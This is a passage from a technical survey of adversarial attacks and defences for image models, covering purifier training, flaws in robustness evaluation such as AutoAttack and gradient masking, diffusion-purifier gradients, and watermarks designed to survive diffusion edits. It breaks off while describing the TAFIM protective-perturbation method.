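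The strength of the inner attack probably explains much of the difference between the datasets. On Imagenette, a 50-step attack without the combined momentum terms reduced the original defence's accuracy only from 89.04% to 80.10%. Most training examples would therefore have been images that the network already classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, even the standard attack came within four points of the improved one, which suggests that strong examples were much easier to find. The datasets also differ in image size, perturbation limit and network, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attack strength.

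A stronger inner attack might solve the problem on Imagenette, but Sitawarin and colleagues could not test this. With ten draws per step, their default for attacks, 50 steps take 500 forward and backward passes per batch, and 1,000 steps would take 10,000. By comparison, the seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used takes seven passes per batch.

### Adversarial Training on Purification

Adversarial training can also update a purifier and leave the classifier alone. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, damage each image with noise and masks, have a generator repair it, and pass the result to a frozen classifier. The damage is meant to destroy the adversarial perturbation along with part of the image. They compared three transformations:

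- Mask: $T(x) = m\odot x$, where $m$ removes random square patches covering a quarter of the image.
- Noise and mask: $T(x) = m\odot(x+\eta)$, where the noise $\eta$ has a standard deviation of 0.25, about eight times the attack's limit of 8/255.
- Noise and four masks: four masks that together cover the whole image, each applied to a noisy copy. The generator repairs each copy, and the final image uses only the repaired patches, so the generator has redrawn every pixel.

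The generator is either DeepFill, a GAN that fills in missing parts of pictures, or an autoencoder. Both start from weights trained on ordinary images. The fine-tuning loss for the GAN is

$$L = \mathbb{E}[D(x')] - \mathbb{E}[D(\hat x)] + \mathbb{E}\lVert x'-\hat x\rVert_1 + \lambda\max_\delta \mathrm{CE}\left(y,\, M(\hat x)\right)$$

where $x' = x+\delta$ is the attacked image, $\hat x = G(T(x'))$ the repaired one, $D$ the discriminator, $M$ the classifier and CE its classification loss. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1.

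The first three terms are the generator's original loss, with attacked images in place of clean ones. The third term compares the repaired image with the attacked image, so it rewards the generator for restoring the perturbation. Only the classification loss opposes this directly. Lin and colleagues accept that the generator may restore a perturbation as long as the classifier still gives the right answer.

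The noise and masks come before the generator, so only the attack has to backpropagate through them. This causes little difficulty because the transformation's derivative is $m$. The generator and the randomness are harder for the attack to handle, and the randomness requires averaging over draws.

AToP's loss is defined using the perturbation that most harms the whole system, but Lin and colleagues trained with examples from FGSM, a one-step attack. AToP could therefore overfit to one-step attacks, and some of its results suggest that it did.

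### One-step overfitting in the AToP results

To compare the three transformations, Lin and colleagues attacked each system on CIFAR-10 before and after fine-tuning. They replaced the purifier's derivative with 1, as in a straight-through estimator. The accuracies, measured on 512 images, were:

| Transformation | Fine-tuned | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
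| Mask | No | 93.36% | 16.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mask | Yes | 93.36% | 91.99% | 43.55% | 39.45% |
| Noise and mask | No | 84.18% | 55.08% | 72.27% | 67.97% |
| Noise and mask | Yes | 90.04% | 89.84% | 84.77% | 84.38% |
| Noise and four masks | No | 75.98% | 67.97% | 70.51% | 70.31% |
| Noise and four masks | Yes | 80.02% | 70.90% | 73.05% | 73.44% |

With the mask alone, fine-tuning raised accuracy under FGSM to within 1.4 points of its level without an attack, but accuracy under PGD rose only from 0% to about 40%. The generator had learned to handle the kind of attack in its training data much better than a stronger one, but the gain under PGD suggests that it also learned something more general from one-step examples.

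With noise and a mask, fine-tuning produced the highest robust accuracy in the table. It also improved accuracy without an attack by almost six points, so part of the benefit comes from training the generator to preserve the information the classifier uses. Lin and colleagues got higher accuracy without an attack but lower robust accuracy when they fine-tuned with clean images instead of adversarial ones.

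The results with four masks are hard to trust. Each output pixel comes from a copy in which the mask had removed that same pixel, so its derivative with respect to the input pixel at the same position is exactly 0. The identity sets each of these derivatives to 1 and all others to 0, which leaves out every pixel that the generator used for the repair. FGSM also did more damage than PGD with 1,000 steps, both before and after fine-tuning, which suggests that the attack used a poor gradient.

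A different attack was much more effective against the four masks. It averaged over 20 draws per step and limited the perturbation's L2 norm to 1.0, whereas changing every pixel by 8/255 gives a norm of 1.74. Accuracy with the fine-tuned generator after 20 steps was 41.60%, compared with 72.07% in the earlier test. The limits aren't directly comparable, because the second attack can concentrate its change in fewer pixels, but such a large drop makes the earlier figure doubtful. Accuracy with noise and a single mask was higher, at 68.75%. Fine-tuning had raised it by 5.7 points in this test and by 13.7 in the earlier one.

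Lin and colleagues also tested attacks that differ from the one used in training. StAdv shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours:

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | No attack | Every pixel within 8/255 | Total length up to 1 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, per-pixel limit | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training, StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure, a diffusion purifier | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |
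| AToP, noise and mask | 89.1% | 71.2% | 73.4% | 56.4% |

Adversarially trained classifiers do well only on the attack they trained against, while both purifiers do well on all three. AToP beats DiffPure by at most 2.5 points, which is close to the sampling error for 512 images. Since DiffPure wasn't trained on any attack, the purifiers probably handle unfamiliar attacks mostly by damaging and repairing the image. Fine-tuning contributes more to AToP's results against attacks with a per-pixel limit, where it raised the GAN's accuracy from 59.57% to 72.85% in a test with a different classifier.

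### AutoAttack and randomised defences

AToP's main results use AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. AutoAttack works well on ordinary classifiers, but a purifier that adds random noise can produce a different output each time it processes the same image.

To save time, AutoAttack usually stops working on an image at the first misclassification. Suppose a perturbation causes an error in 30% of the purifier's random draws. The attack will probably hit an error within a few tries and stop. When the evaluation runs the purifier again, the answer is correct 70% of the time. A longer search might have found a perturbation that causes an error in nearly every draw.

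*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) identifies this selection of examples as the reason AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of random purifiers. To correct this, it evaluates each candidate 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. This lowered measured robust accuracy by up to 10 points, to about the level of PGD with ten draws per step.

The effect was much larger for the random transformations that Sitawarin and colleagues studied. On Imagenette, accuracy was 85.46% under AutoAttack with averaging but 6.34% under their own attack. Even when they counted an image as misclassified after a single error at any point in the process, accuracy under AutoAttack was 77.34%. AutoAttack's mode for random defences was weaker still, leaving accuracy at 88.62%, almost the same as with no attack. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*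 (2022), which introduced DiffPure, also found that the standard mode was sometimes stronger than the random one and reported the lower of the two accuracies.

AutoAttack's weakness also changes which defences look best. *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) compares it with PGD plus averaging on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under PGD with averaging |
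|---|---|---|
| Three adversarially trained classifiers | 61.0–63.4% | 65.0–66.0% |
| ADP (purifier) | 59.5% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure (purifier) | 64.9% | 48.3% |
| GNSP (purifier) | 70.4% | 55.9% |
| FreqPure (purifier) | 70.8% | 45.0% |

Three of the four purifiers beat all the adversarially trained classifiers under AutoAttack, but all four fall well below the classifiers under PGD with averaging. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) had already recommended PGD with averaging for these purifiers, and *ADBM* (2024) similarly uses AutoAttack for adversarially trained classifiers and PGD with averaging for purifiers.

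AToP's 72.85% under AutoAttack is therefore probably too high, by an unknown amount. Later work from the same group has not settled the question. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) argues that the worst result across attacks should count, and it reports PGD with averaging for several purifiers, but not for AToP. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeats AToP's AutoAttack result but gives no new one under PGD with averaging. If AToP lost as much as the four purifiers in the table, its accuracy would be between 47% and 58%. It might lose less, since it needs only one pass through its generator and its gradient is easier to compute.

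### Purifiers in 2025 and 2026

In a 2025 paper, Lin, Nguyen and colleagues describe a purifier with no trained generator. It runs a new optimisation for every image, rebuilding it from a compact mathematical representation, starting at low resolution. They argue that the lack of fixed parameters makes the purifier harder to attack. But a long optimisation is also a well-known cause of vanishing and exploding gradients, so a failed attack on such a system is weak evidence of robustness. Under AutoAttack, an ordinary classifier with this purifier had 55.27% accuracy. The paper's main result, 72.85%, which happens to match AToP's, requires an adversarially trained classifier that already has 67.73% accuracy without the purifier.

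*PurSAMERE* (2026) proposes a purifier that can run without randomness. The attacker can use the same random seed as the defence, so it doesn't need to average over draws. The purifier had 69.08% accuracy under 20 steps of BPDA, compared with 39.16% for the best earlier method. The paper acknowledges that BPDA's gradient is approximate and compensates with up to 200 steps. More steps help if the attack is merely slow, but not if the substitute derivative consistently points the wrong way, as may have happened with the learned stand-ins for BaRT.

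*TARO* (2026) reports 88.56% robust accuracy for a diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10, which is very high. Its attack uses 20 steps, 20 draws per step and a one-step approximation to the gradient through the purification. Each of these choices could have weakened the attack, so it is better to read 88.56% as an upper limit until someone tests the purifier with more steps and a more accurate gradient.

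The measured improvement also depends on the attack. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports that its purifier beat earlier methods by 2.55 points under PGD, 0.64 points under BPDA with averaging, and 0.27 points under AutoAttack.

### Tests for a misleading gradient

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of its gradient:

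- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradient does more damage than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails to reduce accuracy to zero.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger perturbation limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

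These checks take less work than designing a new attack, and researchers still use them. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found an unexplained difference between one-step and ten-step attacks and tested whether gradient masking was the cause. Averaging over two random draws per step changed the ten-step result by a mean of only 1.7 points, and the paper concludes that masking was not responsible. Two draws are a weak test, and averaging can only expose a problem caused by randomness. Better evidence against masking is that doubling the perturbation limit to 16/255 reduced the score to zero on all four groups of tasks.

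Passing all five checks doesn't prove that the gradient is accurate, and neither does an attack that has stopped improving. On Imagenette, extending the standard attack on random transformations from 200 to 800 steps reduced accuracy only from 73.36% to 71.70%, which looks like convergence, but the improved attack eventually reduced accuracy to 6.34%.

More averaging can give the same false reassurance. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021), which introduced the purifier ADP, tested it using BPDA with different numbers of draws:

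| Draws per step | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 76.46% | 72.90% | 69.86% | 68.75% | 67.60% |

The curve seems to be flattening in the high sixties. In the 2024 comparison above, however, PGD with averaging left the same purifier with 33.5%. The choice of attack apparently mattered much more than the number of draws, though the two evaluations may differ in other settings.

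Gradient-free attacks do not use derivatives, so they are useful against rounding and other operations whose derivatives are misleading. They are less useful against random defences, because noise affects the losses they compare. In the strict count of AutoAttack's errors on Imagenette, its gradient-free component reduced accuracy only from 78.03% to 77.34%.

A comparison with finite differences tests the derivative directly. For random directions $r_1,\dots,r_q$ of length 1, the program calculates the measured slope $s_i$ and the slope $p_i$ that the attack's gradient $\hat g$ predicts:

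$$s_i = \frac{L(x+\mu r_i)-L(x-\mu r_i)}{2\mu}, \qquad p_i = r_i^{\top}\hat g$$

If the loss is smooth and the directions are uniformly distributed, the correlation between $s_i$ and $p_i$ equals the cosine of the angle between $\hat g$ and the true gradient. A value near 1 means the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, and a value near 0 means the attack's gradient is no better than a random direction. With $q$ directions, the sampling error is at most about $1/\sqrt{q}$ regardless of image size, so checking a gradient takes far fewer queries than estimating one. For example, 400 directions measure the cosine to within about 0.05.

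The step $\mu$ has to be large enough to cross a rounding threshold. Otherwise the measured slope is 0, which matches the exact derivative even though that derivative is useless to the attack. In the toy example of rounding, with $u = 3.3$, moving $u$ by 0.5 in each direction gives a slope of −3, which is far from the exact derivative of 0 and fairly close to the straight-through gradient of −4. For an attack that changes each pixel by $\alpha$ per step, a sensible choice is $\mu = \alpha\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values, because a typical pixel then changes by about $\alpha$. If the transformation is random, both losses in each difference should use the same random draws, or the measured slopes will be mostly noise.

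The best attack can also differ from image to image. Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if it withstands all of them, instead of reporting average accuracy under the single best attack.

These tests are just as useful during training, when a program can occasionally attack a separate batch of images with many more steps and draws than the inner attack uses. If accuracy keeps rising under the inner attack but stays flat or falls under the stronger one, the network is overfitting to the inner attack. More training on the same examples is then unlikely to help, and the computing time would be better used for a more accurate gradient or a longer attack.

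## Diffusion models as transformations inside training

A diffusion model can edit a photograph according to a written instruction or remove an adversarial perturbation from it. Every operation is differentiable, but backpropagating through dozens of runs of a large network takes so much memory that researchers usually backpropagate through only some of them or use an approximate gradient. Watermark embedders trained with these shortcuts can produce watermarks that survive diffusion edits, but the same shortcuts, along with errors in code meant to compute exact gradients, made diffusion purifiers look much more robust than they are.

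### The derivative of a denoising process

DiffPure first adds noise to the image it receives, up to a chosen noise level $t^*$. It then removes the noise in small steps:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\eta_t$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is a network that estimates the noise in $x_t$, $\eta_t$ is fresh random noise, and $\beta_t$ and $\bar\alpha_t$ are fixed constants. One step has the Jacobian

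$$J_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(I-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial x_t}\right)$$

and the whole purifier has the Jacobian $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;J_1J_2\cdots J_{t^*}$. The fresh noise drops out because it doesn't depend on the image.

In an editing model such as InstructPix2Pix, the photograph enters differently. The process starts from pure noise $z_T$ and gives the network the encoded photograph $c$ as an extra input at every step, so that $z_{t-1}=F_t(z_t,c)$. The derivative is then a sum with one term per step:

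$$\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial c}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial c}$$

### Memory for 50 steps

To multiply a gradient by one of these Jacobians, backpropagation needs the network's activations (its intermediate values) from that step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that tracking five denoising steps took up to 25 GB of memory for a 2 GB model and 256 by 256 pixel images. At about 5 GB per step, 50 steps would need about 250 GB.

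Checkpointing avoids storing most of this. In the forward pass, the program saves only the image between steps. In the backward pass, it takes the last saved image, runs that step again to recover the activations, backpropagates through the step, deletes the activations and moves on to the step before. A colour image of this size has 196,608 values and takes about 0.8 MB, so 50 of them take 39 MB. With 5 GB for the activations of one step and 2 GB for the model, the total is about 7 GB.

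Checkpointing takes more time because it runs each step's forward pass twice. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, 50 steps normally take as long as 150 forward passes, and checkpointing adds another 50. The gradient is unchanged, provided the second run exactly repeats the first.

Checkpointing makes exact gradients possible, but evaluation remains slow because each attack step must average over several random purifications. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reports that evaluating only 1,024 images, with 200 attack steps and 20 purifications per step, took about seven days on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards.

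### What each shortcut leaves out

Backpropagating through only the last $k$ steps saves memory. For an editing model, this keeps $k$ of the $T$ terms in the sum above and discards the photograph's influence on the earlier steps, which set the layout of the edited picture. It can't work for a purifier like DiffPure, because the image enters only at the beginning, so cutting the gradient at any step would disconnect the image from the loss.

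A straight-through estimator uses the identity's derivative for the whole edit, so its gradient ignores which details the edit removed.

Adjoint equations treat denoising as a continuous process. For a process without noise, $dx/dt=f(x,t)$, the gradient $a(t)=\partial L/\partial x(t)$ obeys

$$\frac{da}{dt}=-\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\top}a$$

A solver can integrate this equation from the output back to the input, reconstructing the intermediate images as it goes, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. But the reconstructed images differ slightly from those in the forward pass, and the result is the gradient of an idealised continuous process rather than of the program that ran. The method doesn't save time. A related approximation differentiates a version of the process with fewer, larger steps.

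The option that requires the least compute is to train on an ordinary operation that resembles the diffusion edit. Its gradient is exact, but the networks never receive an edited image, so they learn only what the two operations have in common.

### Robust-Wide: a gradient through the last three steps

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust-Wide*, trained a watermark by passing gradients through InstructPix2Pix itself. Their embedder writes 64 bits into a 512×512-pixel image, the frozen model edits it according to an instruction in 20 steps, and the extractor reads the bits from the edited image. They trained on 20,000 image-instruction pairs with a single A6000 graphics card, whose memory limited the gradient to the last three editing steps.

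The extractor is also trained on each marked image before the edit, and the loss on this unedited image has ten times the weight of the loss on the edited one. Without the loss on unedited images, training failed and the extractor did no better than chance. Hu and colleagues suggest that an extractor trained only on edited images can't locate the watermark.

After editing, the finished system read 2.66% of the bits wrongly. When they left the edit out of training, the error rate was 50.16%. As in other such comparisons, removing the edit changed the extractor's training images as well as the embedder's gradient. The number of steps with a gradient gives a more direct measure:

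| Steps with a gradient | Bit error rate after editing | PSNR of the marked image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.05% | 44.33 dB |
| 2 | 2.92% | 42.14 dB |
| 3 | 2.66% | 41.91 dB |

Backpropagating through a single step is enough to produce a readable watermark. Using two or three steps lowers the error rate but also makes the mark more visible, with a squared error about 1.7 times as large, so the benefit of the longer gradient may be smaller than the table suggests. There is no test that keeps the edit in the forward pass but backpropagates through none of its steps.

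The watermark generalized well to a related editor, ControlNet-InstructPix2Pix, with an error rate of 0.96%. The error rate rose to 9.34% with MagicBrush, which tends to change pictures more. Adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model gave an error rate of 3.91%, and JPEG compression caused almost no errors, although training included neither. Errors were concentrated in the images that the edit had changed most. Brightness changes were also a weakness, with an error rate of 4.07% on their own and 12.29% when an edit followed.

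Hu and colleagues found the watermark mainly along the outlines of objects and in the background. They suggest that these places are closely tied to an image's content, which an edit tends to preserve.

### VINE: blur as a stand-in for editing

In *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked for a method that needs fewer computational resources. They report that truncated gradients gave poor results and that a straight-through estimator failed to converge when they trained from scratch.

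One experiment tested what editing removes by adding a ring-shaped pattern to the low, middle or high frequencies of 1,000 images. Each image was edited with and without the pattern, and the frequency content of the two results was compared. Low-frequency patterns mostly survived, while middle- and high-frequency ones largely disappeared. Pixelation and defocus blur had a similar effect, but JPEG did not.

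They therefore trained their watermark, VINE, on five kinds of blur along with common distortions such as noise and JPEG. In the backward pass, blur weakens each frequency of the gradient by the same factor as in the image. The embedder therefore gets a strong gradient for low frequencies and a weak one for the frequencies that editing would remove, whereas a straight-through estimator would pass the gradient through unchanged.

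VINE writes 100 bits into an image with an adapted version of SDXL-Turbo, a one-step image generator. Lu and colleagues avoided multi-step generators partly because the extraction loss would have to backpropagate through every step. Training prioritizes extraction until the extractor reads more than 85% of the bits correctly, then shifts to image quality, which produces VINE-B. A last stage fine-tunes VINE-B on real InstructPix2Pix edits with a straight-through estimator to produce VINE-R.

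They compared these stages and also tried them with a small embedder. The percentages below are the share of marked images detected when the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked ones:

| Embedder and training | PSNR | Noise, then denoising | InstructPix2Pix | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, no blur | 38.21 dB | 54.61% | 64.24% | 32.62% |
| Small network, blur | 35.85 dB | 86.85% | 80.98% | 62.14% |
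| Small network, blur, then real edits | 31.24 dB | 98.59% | 96.01% | 84.60% |
| SDXL-Turbo, blur (VINE-B) | 40.51 dB | 91.03% | 96.30% | 80.90% |
| SDXL-Turbo, blur, then real edits (VINE-R) | 37.34 dB | 99.66% | 97.46% | 86.86% |

Blur alone greatly improved the small network's results on edits it had never trained on. Fine-tuning on one editor then helped against the others too. But both additions made the mark more visible. For the small network, fine-tuning almost tripled the squared error, so some of the gain probably comes from a stronger signal. Lu and colleagues didn't compare the versions at equal image quality.

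The straight-through estimator probably worked only at the end because the extractor first needs a signal it can read, which Pixel Seal provides with a strong initial watermark. Robust-Wide failed without its loss on unedited images, which fits this explanation.

VINE-R also survived local edits. Its detection rate was 99.96% after UltraEdit edits restricted to one region and 93.04% after ControlNet inpainting, which redraws a masked area. StegaStamp, a 2020 watermark designed for printed photographs, had a higher detection rate after inpainting, 99.06%, but its mark is much more visible.

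VINE-R's detection rate fell to 36.33% in frames produced by image-to-video generation, slightly below TrustMark's 39.60%. Lu and colleagues found that this process weakens patterns at nearly all frequencies, probably because objects and the camera move. Training on blur can't prepare an extractor for this movement because blur leaves everything in place, and their list of training distortions includes no shifts or rotations.

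The published results don't show whether VINE or Robust-Wide is more robust. If unmarked images give random bits, a 100-bit detector can keep false alarms below 0.1% by requiring only about 66 correct bits, so the detection rate can be high even with many bit errors. Watermark strength also matters. Hu and colleagues found that 46.77% of MBRS's bits were wrong after InstructPix2Pix edits, while Lu and colleagues detected MBRS in 83.50% of edited images. Lu and colleagues' MBRS model had a 30-bit message instead of 256 bits, and its PSNR was 16.6 decibels lower, which means about 46 times the squared error.

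Future AI editors may also behave differently from blur, since a better generator might redraw coarse patterns too. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* describes AI editing as replacing the image that carries the watermark, and notes that such attacks grow stronger as generative models improve.

### Diffusion purifiers under more accurate gradients

The gradient through a purifier matters first of all for measuring robustness. For diffusion purifiers, the identity's derivative is a poor substitute for the true one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how purifiers change clean images and found that filters and JPEG stay close to the identity, while diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes. This explains why attacks using the identity's derivative work on filters and JPEG but much less well on diffusion purifiers.

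Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, rebuilt the gradient calculation after finding faults in every earlier checkpointing implementation they examined. In some code, rounding gave the network slightly different time steps on the second run, so the recomputed activations didn't match the original ones. Other code omitted paths from the image to the loss or averaged over too few random draws.

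Robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, has varied widely with the gradient:

| Source of the result | Gradient through the purifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation, cited in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* | Adjoint equations | 70.64% |
| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | Identity | 81.45% |
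| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | Fewer denoising steps | 46.84% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | Checkpointing, 20 attack steps | 55.96% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | Checkpointing, 200 attack steps | 48.93% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected checkpointing, 20 attack steps | 30.86% |

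The evaluations differ in their attacks and test images, so only part of the variation in their results comes from the gradient. A test can also be weak even when the gradient is complete. *ADBM* criticises an earlier evaluation that used checkpointing for having too few attack steps or random draws.

The 30.86% comes from repeating the test in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. As Kassis and colleagues describe that test, an image counts as misclassified if any of 20 purifications leads to an error. They also report a milder test with a single purification, in which accuracy was 48.05%, down from a previously reported 62.11%. But the earlier paper gives 62.11% for a version of DiffPure with added adversarial training and 55.96% for the ordinary purifier, so the fall is closer to 8 points than 14.

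Their most informative comparison purifies each image ten times. It covers DiffPure and GDMP, a purifier that steers its denoising towards the image it received. The table gives the share of images for which all ten answers are correct, and the share for which the most common answer is correct:

| Gradient | DiffPure, all ten | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, all ten | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
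| Identity | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| Earlier checkpointing code | 36.91% | – | 31.05% | – |
| Corrected checkpointing | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |

The earlier code, which was supposed to compute exact gradients, did no better than the identity. Its results come from a different paper and a different attack, though, so a difference of three or four points means little. The majority columns show the effect of the gradient most clearly, because requiring ten correct answers is a strict test even under a weak attack. A purifier with an independent 10% chance of error each time would pass it only 35% of the time.

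Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had instead argued in *DiffHammer* that earlier evaluations were weak because averaging gradients over all random purifications produces an ineffective attack, and they designed a specialised one. But Kassis and colleagues found that, with corrected gradients, the standard attack was about as effective as the specialised attack against DiffPure under majority voting, with a difference of three images out of 256, and more effective against GDMP.

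These results undermine the usual argument for diffusion purifiers, that their output always resembles natural images and so can't contain an adversarial perturbation. The denoising network is itself vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and Kassis and colleagues argue that an attacker with an accurate gradient can find perturbations that make the network produce images the classifier gets wrong.

### When guidance breaks the gradient

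Some purifiers use the incoming image to guide denoising. At each step, they compute the gradient of a distance between the current image and the incoming one, and use it to adjust the current image. An attack on such a purifier has to differentiate that gradient, which requires second derivatives. By default, PyTorch doesn't keep the information needed to compute them.

*TARO* explains what happens when the program treats the guidance as a constant in purifiers that run an optimisation on every image. One step of size $\gamma$ on an objective with second-derivative matrix $H$ has the Jacobian $I-\gamma H$. The computed Jacobian then omits the $-\gamma H$ term, so the attack no longer targets the actual purifier.

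MimicDiffusion is an extreme case because it generates its output from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as guidance. Without the second derivatives, no gradient flows from the loss back to the image. When Kassis and colleagues included these derivatives, MimicDiffusion's robust accuracy fell from the reported 92.67% to 25.78%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. Since voting normally helps the defence, most of the fall probably comes from the repaired gradient.

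Newer designs can add more gradient paths. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets the noise level for each image from a network's estimate of how far the image is from clean data. The noise level then depends on the pixels, and an evaluation that treats it as fixed would ignore that dependence.

### Training a purifier on a one-step gradient

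DiffPure and GDMP use existing diffusion models, trained to remove random noise and not to resist an attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* goes further with Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT), which fine-tunes the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations. Its inner attack doesn't backpropagate through the full denoising process, however. It uses a formula that estimates the clean image from a noisy one in a single step:

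$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The attack takes five gradient steps through this formula and a frozen classifier. Training then updates the diffusion model to recover the original image, again in one step. The classifier's gradient therefore affects the diffusion model's weights only through the perturbations.

ADDT also contains a non-differentiable transformation. Diffusion models are designed for Gaussian noise, so ADDT replaces the perturbation's values with random Gaussian values in the same rank order. Sorting blocks the useful gradient, so ADDT applies the gradient at these Gaussian values directly to the original perturbation, much like a straight-through estimator.

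ADDT raised DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.96% to 62.11%, and from 48.93% to 55.76% under the longer attack. On a smaller diffusion model, fine-tuning on clean images left robust accuracy at 47.27%, while ADDT raised it to 51.46%, so the improvement came from the adversarial examples. On ImageNet, ADDT's gain was only 1.1 points, and 0.5 under the longer attack.

The paper also tested attackers who know every random number the purifier will use. Ordinary purifiers lost most of their robustness against these attackers, which suggests that this robustness came mainly from randomness making the attack's gradient noisy. ADDT also improved accuracy in this test, so the model had learned to remove some perturbations. The absolute accuracies are probably still too high, given how far corrected gradients lowered the accuracy of ordinary DiffPure.

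Training with a one-step gradient prepares the model for perturbations that survive one denoising step, but the complete purifier may be vulnerable to others. Computing the gradient through the complete process would be far slower. The smaller model takes 100 denoising steps, so a five-step inner attack would need 500 network evaluations instead of 5, or 5,000 when averaging over ten draws, excluding backward passes. AToP avoids this because its generator repairs an image in one pass.

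## What protective perturbations and selectively fragile watermarks learn

Someone publishing a photograph can first add a faint perturbation to it that makes a face swap or a personalised image generator fail. The perturbation must still work after a platform compresses and resizes the picture, so the search or network that produces it needs a gradient through these transformations. Unlike a watermark extractor, the targeted model is usually frozen, so it can't be trained to respond to whatever part of the perturbation survives.

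### Optimising each photograph or training a generator

For a single photograph, the goal is a perturbation within a fixed pixel limit that makes the target model fail as badly as possible, averaged over random transformations as in EOT. Most published methods search for it with PGD and start again for every photograph. The alternative is to train a generator $G_\theta$ on many photographs $x$:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,T}\left[L\left(M(T(x+G_\theta(x)))\right)\right]$$

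where $T$ is a random transformation and $L$ measures how badly the target model $M$ fails. Once trained, the generator needs no gradient, and neither the transformation nor the target model has to run when it protects a new picture.

The target model depends on the type of misuse. An editor such as a face-swapping network has fixed weights. In personalisation, the attacker fine-tunes a diffusion model on the protected pictures, so the weights change after the perturbation is fixed. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) considers editing the greater risk because it takes little coding and computing power.

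A trained generator protects pictures much faster than a separate search for each one. In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) report about one second per picture for their generator, PDM, 10.4 seconds for their own 100-step PGD search, and almost 28 minutes for MetaCloak, a 2024 method that also trains copies of the attacker's model. Training PDM took 34 GPU-hours, so it saves computing time over the PGD search only after about 13,000 pictures.

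PDM is itself a diffusion model that refines the perturbation over 50 steps. Park and colleagues also trained the same network to produce it in one pass. They then personalised a model on protected artworks and measured how closely its output matched the artist's style, where lower means better protection:

| Source of the perturbation | Style similarity |
|---|---|
| No protection | 0.414 |
| One fixed pattern for all pictures | 0.356 |
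| Generator, one pass | 0.228 |
| PGD, 100 steps per picture | 0.157 |
| PDM, 50 steps | 0.145 |

A single pass loses some protection but still protects far better than a fixed pattern. PDM matches PGD, partly because it learns first from PGD's perturbations and then directly from the protective loss. Backpropagating that loss through all 50 steps would exceed the available memory, so training backpropagates through only two randomly chosen steps.

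### TAFIM: training a network against face manipulation

*TAFIM* (Aneja, Markhasin and Nießner, 2021) trained a one-pass network to make face-manipulation models output a plain colour instead of an altered face. The colour identifies the model: white for pSp, which reconstructs faces and mixes their styles; blue for the face swapper SimSwap; and red for StyleClip, which edits faces from text.

The network receives the photograph $x$ together with a pattern $\delta_G$ that is the same for every photograph and is trained at the same time. From these it produces the perturbation $\delta$. Leaving out a clamp on the pixel values, the loss is

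$$L=\lVert f(\Psi_q(x+\delta))-y\rVert_2+\lVert f(x+\delta_G)-y\rVert_2+\lambda\left(\lVert\delta\rVert_2+\lVert\delta_G\rVert_2\right)$$

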